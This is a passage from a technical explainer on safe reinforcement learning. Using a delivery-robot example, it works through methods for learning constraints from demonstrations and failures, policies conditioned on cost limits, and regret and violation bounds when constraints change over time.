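Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL, needs neither the reward nor a model of the environment. It describes each demonstrator by a list of features, such as average rates of collision and speeding, and assumes that every unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features.

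Suppose courier A has 0.02 collisions and 0.06 speeding incidents per trip, and courier B has 0.06 and 0.01. Both satisfy the unknown limits. If the robot follows A's policy on a randomly chosen half of its trips and B's on the others, its expected rates are 0.04 and 0.035. This mixture must be safe too. For any cost J_C with limit *d*, and any share λ of trips driven like A,

J_C(mixture) = λ J_C(A) + (1 − λ) J_C(B) ≤ λd + (1 − λ)d = d

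The proof works for any number of constraints and demonstrators, and it doesn't require knowing the weights or the limits. It does require the robot to follow one courier's policy for the whole trip. If courier A passes a tree on the left and courier B passes it on the right, averaging their steering would drive the robot into the tree.

Checking each feature separately can make unsafe behavior look safe. If the unknown rule limits the sum of the collision and speeding rates to 0.08, both couriers obey it, with sums of 0.08 and 0.07. A robot with rates of 0.05 and 0.05 breaks it with a sum of 0.10, even though each of its rates is below the higher of the two couriers' rates for that feature.

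CoCoRL works in three steps:

1. It calculates or estimates the features of each demonstrator.
2. It constructs the convex hull of these points, which contains all their mixtures, and describes the hull by a set of linear limits.
3. It uses an ordinary constrained learning algorithm to find the best policy for a new reward within those limits.

Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set that the demonstrations alone can show to be safe. For any policy outside it, some set of constraints fits all the demonstrations but makes that policy unsafe. For example, a robot with rates of 0.03 and 0.03 lies outside the hull, even though it seems preferable to a mixture of the two couriers with rates of 0.03 and 0.0475. A robot that never collides or speeds is also outside the hull. CoCoRL cannot infer from the demonstrations alone that speeding is bad, since a rule requiring some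 minimum amount of it would fit the couriers just as well. An operator who knows that both features are harmful could use that extra information to also accept every policy whose rates are no higher than those of some mixture, which would remove much of the unnecessary caution.

The hull grows with the variety of the demonstrators. If they are optimal for different rewards, each of them reaches a corner of the true safe set, and CoCoRL eventually finds the best safe policy. The number of demonstrators that guarantees this with probability 1 − δ is

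k ≥ log(δ/V) / log(1 − δ/V)

where V is the largest possible number of corners. For 20 corners and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,400 demonstrators. The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features. None of this affects safety, which requires only that the demonstrators be safe.

The robot also has to estimate the couriers' rates from recordings. Lindner and colleagues show how many trips are enough to keep the error in every cost below ε. With two features, two constraints, two couriers, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, their bound requires about 440,000 trips from each courier. Such worst-case bounds usually require far more data than an application needs, but they show that a few recorded trips are weak evidence about rare collisions.

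### How CoCoRL performed on new tasks

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on small grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent may visit only a limited number of times. Its policies were always safe and came close to the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. The three methods that learned a reward or a penalty were all unsafe, including one that knew the demonstrators' true rewards.

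A method that copied the demonstrators perfectly and chose the best copy for each new reward did as well as CoCoRL until the dynamics changed. The demonstrators had learned on a grid where 20% of moves went in a random direction, and their policies became unsafe on a grid where every move succeeded.

The second test used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. CoCoRL learned its constraints from left and right turns and then had to drive straight ahead. In another version, it learned among defensive drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. It stayed safe in both cases and earned a high reward with about 200 demonstrations. The methods that learned a penalty mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. They violated the constraints more often on the new task, where the size of the penalty was probably wrong.

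CoCoRL sometimes failed to find any policy within the hull, especially when the hull was small. It then used a default controller that stopped before the intersection, which was safe but earned no reward. The demonstrations were also synthetic, generated by policies optimized under the true constraints. With real couriers, one unsafe driver would be enough to add an unsafe corner to the hull. An incomplete list of features is just as serious, because CoCoRL cannot constrain the distance to pedestrians if the recordings do not include it.

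As with ICRL, all these results concern the final policy. The hull provides a cost and a limit before learning starts, but the constrained learning algorithm in the third step may exceed that limit while it searches for a solution.

### Several tasks and adjustable caution

Yoo and Seo attribute some of ICRL's excessive caution to learning from demonstrations of a single task. If every recorded delivery goes north, the demonstrations provide no evidence that the southern streets are safe. Their method, DIAL, learns one constraint from demonstrations of several tasks. It assumes that all the demonstrators acted safely in the original environment but allows for differences in how much risk they took.

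DIAL replaces the single number ζ(τ) with a beta distribution over plausible values between 0 and 1. It then takes the distribution's conditional value at risk, which here is the average of the lowest fraction λ of values, because low values mean danger.

Suppose two trajectories both have an average estimate of 0.67. The first has little data, and its distribution has parameters 2 and 1. The second has much more data, and its parameters are 200 and 100. The average of the lowest quarter of the distribution is 0.33 for the first and 0.63 for the second. A robot that uses λ = 0.25 will therefore avoid the first trajectory, while one that uses λ = 1 rates them equally.

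While learning from demonstrations, DIAL draws λ at random so that the constraint network covers every degree of caution. It also trains a policy to visit as many different states as possible within the inferred constraint. For a new task, training starts from this policy, the constraint network stays fixed, and the designers choose λ by trying several values.

Yoo and Seo tested DIAL in simulated driving and robot control. One driving test, similar to CoCoRL's, used demonstrations of left and right turns and then set a new destination in aggressive traffic. They report better safety and higher success rates than the methods they compared it with. However, trying several values of λ on a real street would be risky, because an operator would have to run the less cautious settings to find out that they were unsafe.

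### Asking for the demonstration that settles the question

A courier who has nothing to deliver across the plaza provides no evidence about whether crossing it is allowed. An operator can get that evidence by asking a courier to go from one side to the other. If the courier drives straight across the 40-meter-wide plaza, crossing is allowed, but if the courier takes a 63-meter detour around the edge, crossing is probably forbidden.

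Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate the choice of such requests. They assume that demonstrators take the shortest path available, at least compared with small variations of it. A path that bends for no known reason must then be touching an unknown obstacle, and the direction of the bend reveals which way the obstacle's edge runs. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

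1. It finds the points where the recorded paths touch an unknown obstacle.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to these points and draws several plausible boundaries from it.
3. On each boundary, it finds the point where the model is most uncertain.
4. It chooses a start and a goal so that the shortest path between them should touch the boundary near that point, and requests a demonstration.
5. It adds the new demonstration to the data and repeats the process.

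In simulations, Qiu and colleagues compared their method with choosing starts and goals at random. For a quadcopter that had to avoid an hourglass-shaped obstacle, their method classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points correctly, compared with 94.2% for random choices. The gain was smaller for a point moving around a rectangle, from 96.9% with random choices to 97.6% with their method. They also report better results with a real robot arm, but give no accuracy figure because the arm's seven joints made it hard to sample enough test points.

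Neither the learner nor the demonstrator has to violate the constraint to locate its edge. But the chosen start or goal may itself be unsafe. In some cases, the algorithm accepts a point with an estimated 30% probability of being safe, so the demonstrator must be free to refuse a request. Detours that the demonstrator takes by preference would also mislead the algorithm. If a courier goes around the plaza to enjoy the shade, the algorithm will infer an obstacle. The simulations could not reveal this weakness, because an optimizer generated their demonstrations by minimizing path length.

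A constraint learned with 99% accuracy can also cause problems in practice, because a robot that takes the shortest path drives along the edges of obstacles, where mistakes are most likely. Qiu and colleagues measured how well the algorithm recovered the constraint, but did not train an agent with the recovered constraint and count its violations.

### What recorded failures add

Safe demonstrations give examples from only one side of the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior. Suppose recordings show couriers approaching a corner at speeds of up to 0.5 meters per second. The speed limit could be 0.5, or there could be no limit. If another recording contains a crash at 1.5 meters per second, the highest safe speed is probably between the two. A near miss at 0.9 would narrow the range further.

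*Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) introduces CERES, which learns limits on actions from good and bad trajectories. A neural network predicts a set of linear limits for each state and is trained so that good actions satisfy all of them and bad actions break at least one. During learning, the agent replaces any action that breaks a limit with the nearest permitted one, much as in the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. CERES can also learn the limits at the same time as the task, but then the bad trajectories are the agent's own failures.

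A recorded crash does not identify the action that caused it. The robot that approached a wall at 2 meters per second, for instance, made its mistake before the last 2 meters. Recovery RL, from Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), handles this by training a safety critic on recorded violations before the task begins:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here *c* is 1 if the step violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If γ = 0.8 and a recording shows the robot driving until it hits the wall, the estimate is 1 at the collision step, 0.8 one step earlier, and 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41 at the three steps before that. If other recordings show the robot braking in time from the same states, the estimates for braking stay low.

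The task policy then pursues reward alone. A recovery policy, trained to lower the estimated risk, takes over whenever the estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and one step per second, it takes over three steps before the collision, when the robot is at least 6 meters from the wall. With γ = 0.5, the estimate one step before the collision is 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold, so the recovery policy would take over in the last 2 meters, when it can no longer stop the robot. Recorded violations therefore help only if the critic's estimate exceeds the threshold while the robot can still stop.

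Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on a real robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. The method balanced successes and violations better than the earlier methods they compared it with. The critic keeps learning from new violations during the task, which means it still makes errors at that stage.

SAFER, from Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022), uses recorded failures to learn safe skills, which are short patterns of action that an agent can combine for a new task. Earlier methods learned skills mainly from successful recordings, and Slack and colleagues found that ignoring failures could encourage unsafe behavior. For example, a courier who squeezes past a pedestrian and arrives on time has succeeded at the task, so the maneuver can become a skill. SAFER uses recordings labeled as unsafe to distinguish this maneuver from the safer habit of going around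 the pedestrian. On simulated grasping tasks inspired by the board game Operation, in which players must not touch the sides of an opening, it was both safer and more successful than earlier skill-learning methods.

### Getting unsafe examples without an accident

The violation counts for the three methods start when the task does, so they leave out violations that occur while the unsafe demonstrations are being recorded. If couriers collide on one trip in 1,000, recording 120 collisions takes about 120,000 trips. Using records of past accidents causes no new accidents. A company with a large fleet may have enough of these records, but there are none for a new kind of robot.

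An operator can also stage violations under supervision, for example by steering the robot slowly into foam blocks. These recordings show which obstacles the robot must not touch, but they can be misleading about speed. At 0.2 meters per second, the robot can stop within 2 centimeters, so it can brake just before contact. A critic trained only on slow collisions has no examples of a crash that became unavoidable 2 meters before impact. A simulator can supply fast collisions, provided its brakes and surfaces match the real ones.

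Blocked actions are another source of unsafe examples. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, each human intervention supplied one without a catastrophe. Like staged crashes, though, these examples cover only the kinds of failure that came up during data collection, which is probably why the Road Runner agent got past its Blocker.

Methods that learn from safe demonstrations tend to be too cautious. CoCoRL excludes a harmless policy if it is not among the mixtures of the demonstrators' policies, whereas a critic trained on crashes may approve a dangerous action that resembles none of them. An operator who must avoid even one serious accident has reason to prefer too much caution, and can then reduce it by requesting demonstrations where the robot is most uncertain.

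## One policy for many cost limits and constraints

An operator who allows the delivery robot 0.05 collisions per trip downtown might allow 0.10 on an industrial estate. Under the higher limit, the best share of short routes is

p = (0.10 − 0.01) / 0.19 ≈ 0.47

The share rises from 21% to 47%, and the reward rises from 6.84 to 7.89 per trip. If the robot keeps its 21% policy on the estate, it earns about 1.05 less reward per trip. If it still uses the 47% policy when it returns downtown, it causes collisions at twice the permitted rate.

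Most of the methods described so far fix the limit before training, so each new limit requires a new training run, which may cause more accidents. This applies even to SPACE, which can use a demonstrator with a different limit but trains the learner for only one. A constraint-conditioned policy π(a|s, d) takes the limit *d* as an input, so the operator can change it without retraining.

For the two routes, the formula p = (d − 0.01)/0.19 is a single policy that covers every limit d between 0.01 and 0.20. Giving the robot the right Lagrange multiplier instead of the limit would not work, because the multiplier is 21.05 for all of these limits. An agent that doesn't know the collision rates has to learn how its behavior should depend on the limit, usually from experience with only a few limits.

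### Estimating values for limits the agent has not tried

The simplest approach is to add the limit to the state and train with an ordinary constrained algorithm under several limits. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a policy trained this way on a few limits often failed to tell them apart. Their own method, CCPO, first splits each value estimate into two parts:

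Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d)

Here ψ is a list of features of the state and action, and z is a list of weights that depends only on the limit. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. CCPO learns one such product for reward and another for cost.

Suppose the robot makes two trips per shift, and the limit applies to each trip. If it takes the short route first and then follows the best policy for the limit *d*, it causes 0.2 + d collisions on average, compared with 0.01 + d if it takes the long route first. With z(d) = (1, d), the features are (0.2, 1) for the short route and (0.01, 1) for the long one. Data from the limits 0.05 and 0.15 are enough to fit a straight line for each route, so the robot can calculate the expected number of collisions for a limit of 0.10 without having tried that limit.

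The line is wrong for limits outside the range from 0.01 to 0.20. At a limit of 0.005, it predicts 0.005 collisions on the second trip, but even the long route causes 0.01. At a limit of 0.30, it predicts 0.30, although always taking the short route causes only 0.20. Extrapolating to stricter limits is more dangerous here because it underestimates the number of collisions.

CCPO then uses these estimates to train the policy. For each of many limits, including limits under which no agent collected data, it calculates the best distribution of actions:

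q(a|s, d) is proportional to π(a|s, d) exp((Q_r − λ Q_c) / η)

Q_r and Q_c are the value estimates for reward and cost. The Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the limit, and η controls how far the new distribution may depart from the current policy. CCPO finds λ and η for each limit by solving a small optimization problem. It then fits one policy network to the distributions for all the limits at once, while restricting how much the network can change in one update.

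Suppose the robot's current policy makes half its trips short at every limit, and η is 1. For a limit of 0.05, λ is 28.0 and the share of short trips falls to 21%. For a limit of 0.10, λ is 21.6 and the share falls to 47%. The policy network then learns to produce each share when given the corresponding limit as input.

Yao and colleagues prove that, with a chosen level of confidence, the excess cost at any limit within the target range is at most

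constant × σ K √M / N^β

N is the number of limits, spaced evenly over the range, used to collect data. M is the number of features, and K bounds their size. The proof assumes that the values split into two parts as above and that the weights z(d) nearly follow a polynomial, with σ measuring their deviation from it. The constant and the exponent β depend on the degree of the polynomial. More training limits reduce the bound, but the polynomial assumption is hard to check in advance. The robot's costs change linearly with the limit up to 0.20 and then stay flat, and other tasks may have similar abrupt changes in slope wherever a higher limit makes a new strategy possible.

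### How CCPO performed

Yao and colleagues collected data at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested the policy at 13 limits from 10 to 70. Simulated balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots had to run between two boundaries or circle inside a safe zone. The table gives the average excess cost per episode, with episodes below the limit counted as zero.

| Task | CCPO | Limit added to the state, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | Blend of separate policies, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier |
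|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.59 | 5.32 | 4.50 |
| Car, circling | 1.60 | 12.18 | 7.84 |
| Drone, circling | 0.32 | 13.24 | 6.55 |
| Drone, running | 0.23 | 8.66 | 47.97 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 3.13 | 8.47 | 0.22 |

CCPO had the lowest excess cost on four of the five tasks. With the four-legged robot, the blend was much safer than CCPO and earned only about 5% less reward. For the circling drone at limits outside the training set, a similar blend of PPO-trained policies was also slightly safer than CCPO, but it earned only 55% as much reward.

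For a limit of 30, the blend gives equal weight to the policies trained for 20 and 40. Its weights can be negative for limits outside the trained range, so they can't be probabilities, and the blend presumably combines the policies' actions. This can be unsafe even if both policies are safe, just as averaging two couriers' steering can be. An operator could instead choose one of the two policies at random for each episode. If both policies met their own limits, the expected cost would then be at most 30, by the argument behind CoCoRL's convex hull. But episodes with the policy trained for 40 could still have a cost of about 40, and no such mixture is guaranteed to meet a limit below 20.

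Removing the split value estimates from CCPO raised the circling drone's excess cost from 0.32 to 8.67 but barely changed the ball's. Even after the number of limits available to the TRPO blend was doubled, its excess cost averaged 12.49 over four tasks, compared with 0.69 for CCPO. These averages leave out the four-legged robot, the one task where the blend was safer.

These figures describe the finished policy. The agents that collected the data learned by acting in the environment, and one of them had a cost limit of 60. An operator who needs a limit of 20 in deployment would therefore have to accept a higher cost during training to get a policy that also works at 60. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real street the wider range of limits could mean more accidents.

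### Asking a sequence model for a safe result

Training on recorded data avoids new accidents. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which treats control as a prediction problem. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, predicts the next action from recent states and actions, plus the total reward and total cost still to come in the recording.

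At run time, the operator sets target totals for reward and cost. Suppose the reward target is 80 and the cost target is 10. If the first step earns a reward of 2 and incurs a cost of 1, the targets for the next step are 78 and 9. The network outputs an action like those that followed similar states and targets in the recordings.

The reward and cost targets can conflict. If no recording with a cost of 10 or less earned more than 60, the network has no example of how to earn 80 within that limit, and it might exceed the limit to reach the reward target. CDT therefore adds relabeled copies of safe recordings to the training data. For example, it might copy the best recording within the limit, which earned 60 at a cost of 8, and relabel the copy's totals as 80 and 10. This trains the network to respond to conflicting targets with the best safe behavior in the recordings.

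A recording can also look safe by luck. If the delivery robot takes the short route on all ten trips in a day, it earns 100 and has about an 11% chance of avoiding any collision. A network given targets of 100 for reward and 0 for cost may copy one of these collision-free days, although the same behavior causes two collisions a day on average. Liu and colleagues filter out unusual recordings and sometimes relabel others near the best one. Filtering out rare cases would not solve the robot's problem, because about one in nine short-route days has no collision.

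In tests with a cost limit of 10, CDT met the limit on all five tasks, with an average cost of 72% of the limit. Imitating only the safe recordings also met it on every task but earned less reward. An ordinary decision transformer with only a cost target added had an average cost of more than four times the limit. Without the relabeled recordings, CDT's cost was 54% over the limit.

When Liu and colleagues changed CDT's target cost without retraining, its actual cost followed the target. Once the target exceeded the highest cost in the data, the actual cost leveled off, so the policy remained safe. Extrapolating to higher limits is easier than extrapolating to lower ones, because a policy that doesn't use a higher limit misses out on reward but does not violate the limit. The data also included violations. Liu and colleagues collected it by recording a constrained agent throughout its training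 while gradually raising its cost limit.

SaFormer provides a test in the harder direction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SaFormer*, also condition a transformer on the cost limit, but the network chooses the reward target itself. At each step, it works as follows:

1. It proposes several reward targets that should be compatible with the remaining cost budget.
2. It proposes an action for each target.
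3. A critic predicts the future cost of each action and rejects those that exceed the remaining budget.
4. The agent takes the remaining action with the highest reward target. If none remain, it samples new proposals.

Zhang and colleagues tested SaFormer on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The cost was the total torque on its joints, a measure of motor wear. The policies met 11 of 12 limits taken from the range of the recorded costs. Many of these limits were close together, though. For two of the datasets, the highest of the four limits was less than 2% above the lowest (4,490 to 4,526 for one and 4,201 to 4,266 for the other).

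The limit SaFormer missed was 3,928, where its average cost was 4,203. To test extrapolation, the researchers removed all recordings with a cost below 3,928 and then set five limits from 3,700 to 3,900. SaFormer's cost fell as the limit fell, but it exceeded all five limits, with costs between 4,046 and 4,164.

SaFormer met all of these limits after further training with 200 new trajectories, almost as many as the original dataset's 202. Exceeding a torque limit while collecting these trajectories wears out a motor a little sooner, but if the cost counted collisions with people, an operator could not accept 200 trial runs with a policy that had already failed at the new limit.

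The critic also matters within the recorded range. In an experiment with three simulated robots, SaFormer without it exceeded the limit in more than half of the cases. A network's response to a cost target therefore needs checking. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a more recent method of this kind, with a guarantee that violations become exponentially rarer as the safety margin grows. The guarantee assumes suitably safe training data and accurate cost predictions in deployment.

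*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses how to choose the reward target. Its method, PLS, trains one policy offline and then adjusts only the target once the policy begins to act. With a cost limit of 20, PLS was the only method compared that satisfied the constraint in every task. It also reportedly stayed safe while trying out different targets, when an unsuitable one would cause harm.

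### Switching between a fast policy and a careful one

A single network does not have to represent the behavior for every limit. Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS), from Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trains one policy to maximize reward and another to minimize cost, both from recorded data. At each step, both policies propose an action, and an action passes if

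cost so far + Q_c(s, a) ≤ d

Here Q_c(s, a) estimates the cost of taking the action and then following the careful policy. CAPS takes the passing action with the highest estimated reward. If neither passes, it takes the action with the lower estimated cost.

Suppose the delivery robot has already incurred a cost of 0.02. The fast policy would send it down an alley with an estimated cost of 0.04, and the careful policy would send it along a sidewalk with an estimated cost of 0.01. With a limit of 0.05, only the sidewalk is allowed, because the alley would bring the total to 0.06. With a limit of 0.10, both are allowed, and the robot takes the alley because it earns more reward. The operator changes only the limit, and neither policy needs retraining.

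This check resembles SOOPER's and has the same weakness as in the example of the ten driveways, since risks that turn out well add nothing to the cost so far. The theorem for CAPS accounts for this. With perfect cost estimates and at least one policy that can meet the limit, the expected cost over T steps is at most

d + T × ε

where ε is the largest difference in minimum future cost between the possible outcomes of one action. If every action has only one possible outcome, ε is zero and the limit holds exactly. For the driveways, ε is 1, so the bound is 0.05 + 10 = 10.05, which is far too high to reassure an operator.

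Chemingui and colleagues tested CAPS on 38 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark of recorded data for offline safe learning. They paired it with two standard offline algorithms and compared both versions with CDT. When results were averaged over three limits, the two versions stayed safe on 34 and 30 tasks, and CDT on 19. An average can hide a violation at the strictest limit, so the results for separate limits are more informative. In this table, the higher limit in each pair is for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

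| Cost limits | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC and behavioral cloning | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 18 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| 10 or 20 | 28 of 38 | 24 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| 20 or 40 | 33 of 38 | 32 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| 40 or 80 | 33 of 38 | 35 of 38 | 25 of 38 |

At the strictest limits, every method failed on more than half of the tasks. CAPS may have failed partly because its two policies share most of their network. Sharing improved results overall by making the careful policy less overcautious, but it also made that policy less safe as a fallback. In one navigation task, it raised the careful policy's cost from nearly 0 to about 20, so falling back on that policy cannot reliably meet a limit of 10.

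The IQL version was safer than CDT but earned less reward. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it averaged 36% on the benchmark's reward scale, compared with 54% for CDT, whose average cost was over the limit. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), a newer method that conditions its safety check on the remaining budget kept its average cost within the limit on four navigation tasks. But on the two button-pressing tasks, its reward was at most 16% of the scale, and its cost varied widely.

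*CORMA* (2026) extends the approach of CDT to policies with several constraints. Four kinds of cost with three possible limits each already give 81 combinations, so an operator who tests each limit separately could miss a combination that the policy handles badly.

### Changing the constraint itself

The operator may also want to forbid something new, such as entering a plaza during a festival. Changing the limit on collisions wouldn't keep the robot out. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify such a constraint at run time with an image of the situation to avoid.

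Their method adds a safety filter to an existing task policy. It relies on a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short description of the state and predicts how actions will change it. AnySafe compares the current state with the user's image and calculates a similarity between −1 and 1. It then estimates a safety value,

V = the negative of the highest similarity the robot will reach if it does its best to stay away

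Suppose the user tolerates similarities up to 0.6. If the task policy's next action would lead to a state with V = −0.7, the robot could no longer avoid exceeding this limit, so a fallback policy takes over. A state with V = −0.4 is acceptable. AnySafe trains the filter inside the world model, using randomly chosen images from its data as forbidden situations to prepare the filter for many different requests.

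To match the user's idea of "too close", AnySafe sets the threshold on the similarity score using pairs of images that the user has labeled as similar. With 99 such pairs and a permitted miss rate of 10%, it would choose the threshold so that 90 pairs count as too close. This ensures that, on average, the filter recognizes at least 90% of new pairs of the same kind. The guarantee does not cover V, which also depends on predictions about the future.

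In a driving simulation, Agrawal and colleagues started the car from 250 positions where it could still avoid the forbidden area. AnySafe's fallback policy succeeded from 92.4% of them, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on a single fixed area, so being able to change the constraint did not reduce safety. The car still failed in about one run in 13. A filter given the car's true position succeeded in 98.8% of runs, so many of these failures probably came from learning from images.

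AnySafe was also tested on a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table, with images showing where the chocolates must not go. It kept the chocolates far enough away in more than 98% of the measurements. It also recognized a new forbidden region between two old ones, which three separately trained filters all missed. This was again interpolation, and the paper limits its claims to images that the world model has seen in training.

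An image can leave the user's intention unclear. A photo of the delivery robot among café tables might mean that the plaza is off limits or that the robot should avoid tables everywhere. AnySafe resolves this ambiguity with a component trained on labeled examples of similarity. In the sweeping test, the labels described the objects' positions, so the filter probably could not have learned from one photo that the robot must not crush a chocolate. Training the world model also required 1,300 recorded runs. In 1,000 of them the arm moved randomly, which would require another safeguard near people.

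A written constraint can sometimes make the intention clearer. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train a similar filter that takes a written constraint as input. On tasks such as wiping a table and stacking blocks, the filter reduced violations and transferred partly to new constraints from the families they tested. Because the transfer was only partial, a filter can accept a new constraint and still fail to enforce it, so an operator has to test it on that constraint before relying on it.

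*CS-Pi* (2026) leaves the trained policy unchanged and applies the new constraint when sampling an action. In one example, a robot arm must open a drawer without touching a wine glass beside it. The simplest solution is to draw actions from the policy until one satisfies the constraint, but if only one action in 1,000 does, this takes 1,000 attempts on average. Moving an unsafe action to the nearest safe one is faster, but the new action may no longer open the drawer. CS-Pi is designed to sample actions that are both safe and likely under the original policy. Someone must still specify the constraint before the arm reaches for the drawer, so the method does not protect against unannounced changes.

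## Constraints that change while the agent is learning

A policy that takes the constraint as an input can follow a new limit as soon as somebody announces it. Many changes come without an announcement, and some happen while the agent is still learning. There are three cases:

- The rule changes. For example, the city halves the number of collisions it permits.
- The world changes, so the same rule forbids different actions. A speed that is safe on dry pavement may be too fast on wet pavement.
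- The trainer changes the rule on purpose, for instance by permitting more collisions early in training than later.

An unannounced change can do harm before the agent detects it. Suppose the schools reopen, and the short route now causes 0.4 collisions per trip instead of 0.2. The delivery robot's 21% policy then causes about 0.092 collisions per trip, nearly twice the limit of 0.05. To stay within the limit, the robot should take the short route on only 10% of trips. But over 100 trips, the 21% policy causes about nine collisions instead of the expected five, and chance alone often shifts such a count by two or three. By the time the robot has good evidence of the change, it has caused several extra collisions.

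### Measuring how much changes

A CMDP is non-stationary if its rewards, costs or dynamics change over time. Theorems about such problems need a number for the total amount of change. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, use a variation budget B. It adds up the largest changes in reward, in cost and in the dynamics from each episode to the next. (They write the constraint as a minimum utility instead of a maximum cost, which makes no difference here.)

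Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, measure the distance from a single fixed environment instead. For costs, this distance is

C = min over fixed costs c of Σ_t ‖E[c_t] − c‖₁

where c_t are the costs in episode *t*, and the bars add up the differences over all states and actions. They calculate the same quantity for rewards and call the larger of the two the corruption C.

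The two measures can differ widely. The table compares them for two ways the short route's collision rate might rise from 0.2 to 0.4 over 1,000 trips.

| Change | Variation budget B | Corruption C |
|---|---|---|
| The rate rises for good after trip 500 | 0.2 | 100 |
| The rate is higher on 10 isolated trips | 4 | 2 |

A bound based on B is therefore more useful when changes are rare but permanent, and one based on C when the environment always returns to normal.

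### What the bounds promise

Wei and colleagues' main algorithm divides training into frames and starts over in each one, because old data may no longer be valid. With a million episodes and B = 8, a frame lasts about 1,000 episodes. Within a frame, the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated reward plus a weighted estimate of utility. At the end of the frame, the algorithm raises the weight if the utility was too low. It also resets all its estimates to the highest possible values.

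After a reset, the agent therefore treats every action as perfectly safe until it has tried it again. This is a sensible way to find out whether a formerly dangerous street has become quiet. But if the street is still dangerous, the robot has to cause new collisions to relearn that.

If the algorithm is given B, its regret over K episodes grows as B^(1/3) K^(4/5), ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem. If it has to find a suitable frame length by trial, the regret grows as B^(1/3) K^(8/9). With B fixed, halving the average regret per episode takes 32 times as many episodes in the first case and 512 times as many in the second.

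Wei and colleagues also prove zero constraint violation, but they add up violations across episodes in a way that lets safer episodes cancel unsafe ones. The algorithm aims for slightly more safety than the limit requires, so that later episodes offset earlier violations. A robot that exceeded its limit for 200 trips after every change and then drove more cautiously than necessary for the rest of the frame could still score zero. The result also holds only when the number of episodes, K, is large enough. For the delivery robot, with two routes and a safe option 0.04 below the limit, the paper's formula requires more than 10^44 trips. Worst-case constants usually overstate what an algorithm needs in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for any training run that an operator could carry out.

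Stradi and colleagues count total violation without letting safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. They prove that both regret and total violation over T episodes grow at most as √T + C, again ignoring logarithms. If C stays constant, running four times as many episodes roughly halves the bound on average violation. If the environment changes permanently halfway through, as in the first row of the table, C grows in proportion to T, and the bound no longer guarantees that the average violation shrinks.

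Their algorithm allows for change by widening its margins of error. After N visits to a state and action, it adds C/N + C/T to the usual margin. With N = 100, T = 10,000 and C = 10, this adds about 0.1. The algorithm assumes the most favorable reward and cost within the margin. SOOPER does the opposite and adds uncertainty to the estimated cost. An optimistic agent learns quickly which actions are unsafe because it tries them, so the bound limits the total violation but doesn't prevent early violations. If C is unknown, a second algorithm runs several copies of the first with different guesses of C and chooses which copy to follow in each episode.

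### Why no algorithm can handle arbitrary change

Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that, if an adversary can choose the constraints, no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and violation grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Stradi and colleagues explain that this result applies when regret is measured against the best fixed policy that meets the limit on average over all episodes.

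A small example shows why. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 trips and may brush against pedestrians 0.5 times per trip on average. On the first 500 trips, the short route earns 1 and causes one brush, while the long route earns nothing and causes none. Neither route earns anything afterward, and one of two things happens:

- The streets become quiet, and neither route causes any more brushes. Always taking the short route would have earned 500 with an average of 0.5 brushes per trip, which is within the limit.
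- The streets become crowded, and both routes cause one brush on every trip. Always taking the long route would have just met the limit.

Let *p* be the share of the first 500 trips on which the robot takes the short route. If the streets become quiet, its regret is 500(1 − *p*). If they become crowded, it exceeds the total limit by 500*p*. The robot has to choose *p* before it knows which will happen. The two numbers add up to 500, so at least one is 250 or more, and both grow in proportion to the number of trips.

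This holds even though a lack of brushes in one half can offset brushes in the other. If the halves could not offset each other, knowing the future would not help either. In the quiet case, always taking the short route meets the limit on average but exceeds it on each of the first 500 trips.

Wei and colleagues avoid the conflict by comparing the agent with a policy that may change between episodes but must meet the limit in each one. In the quiet case, that policy takes the short route on half of the early trips and earns only 250. They also assume that some policy meets the limit by some margin in every episode, which rules out the crowded case. Accepting less reward is another way to avoid the conflict. According to Stradi and colleagues, a 2023 algorithm by Germano and colleagues keeps the violation low, counted with cancellation, but guarantees only a fraction of the best reward.

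### Adjusting the constraint to the conditions

Real changes are seldom as unfavorable to the agent as those in this example. Traffic gets heavier every morning, and wet pavement affects the tenth braking maneuver much as it affects the first. An agent that recognizes the conditions can therefore adjust before it has had many accidents.

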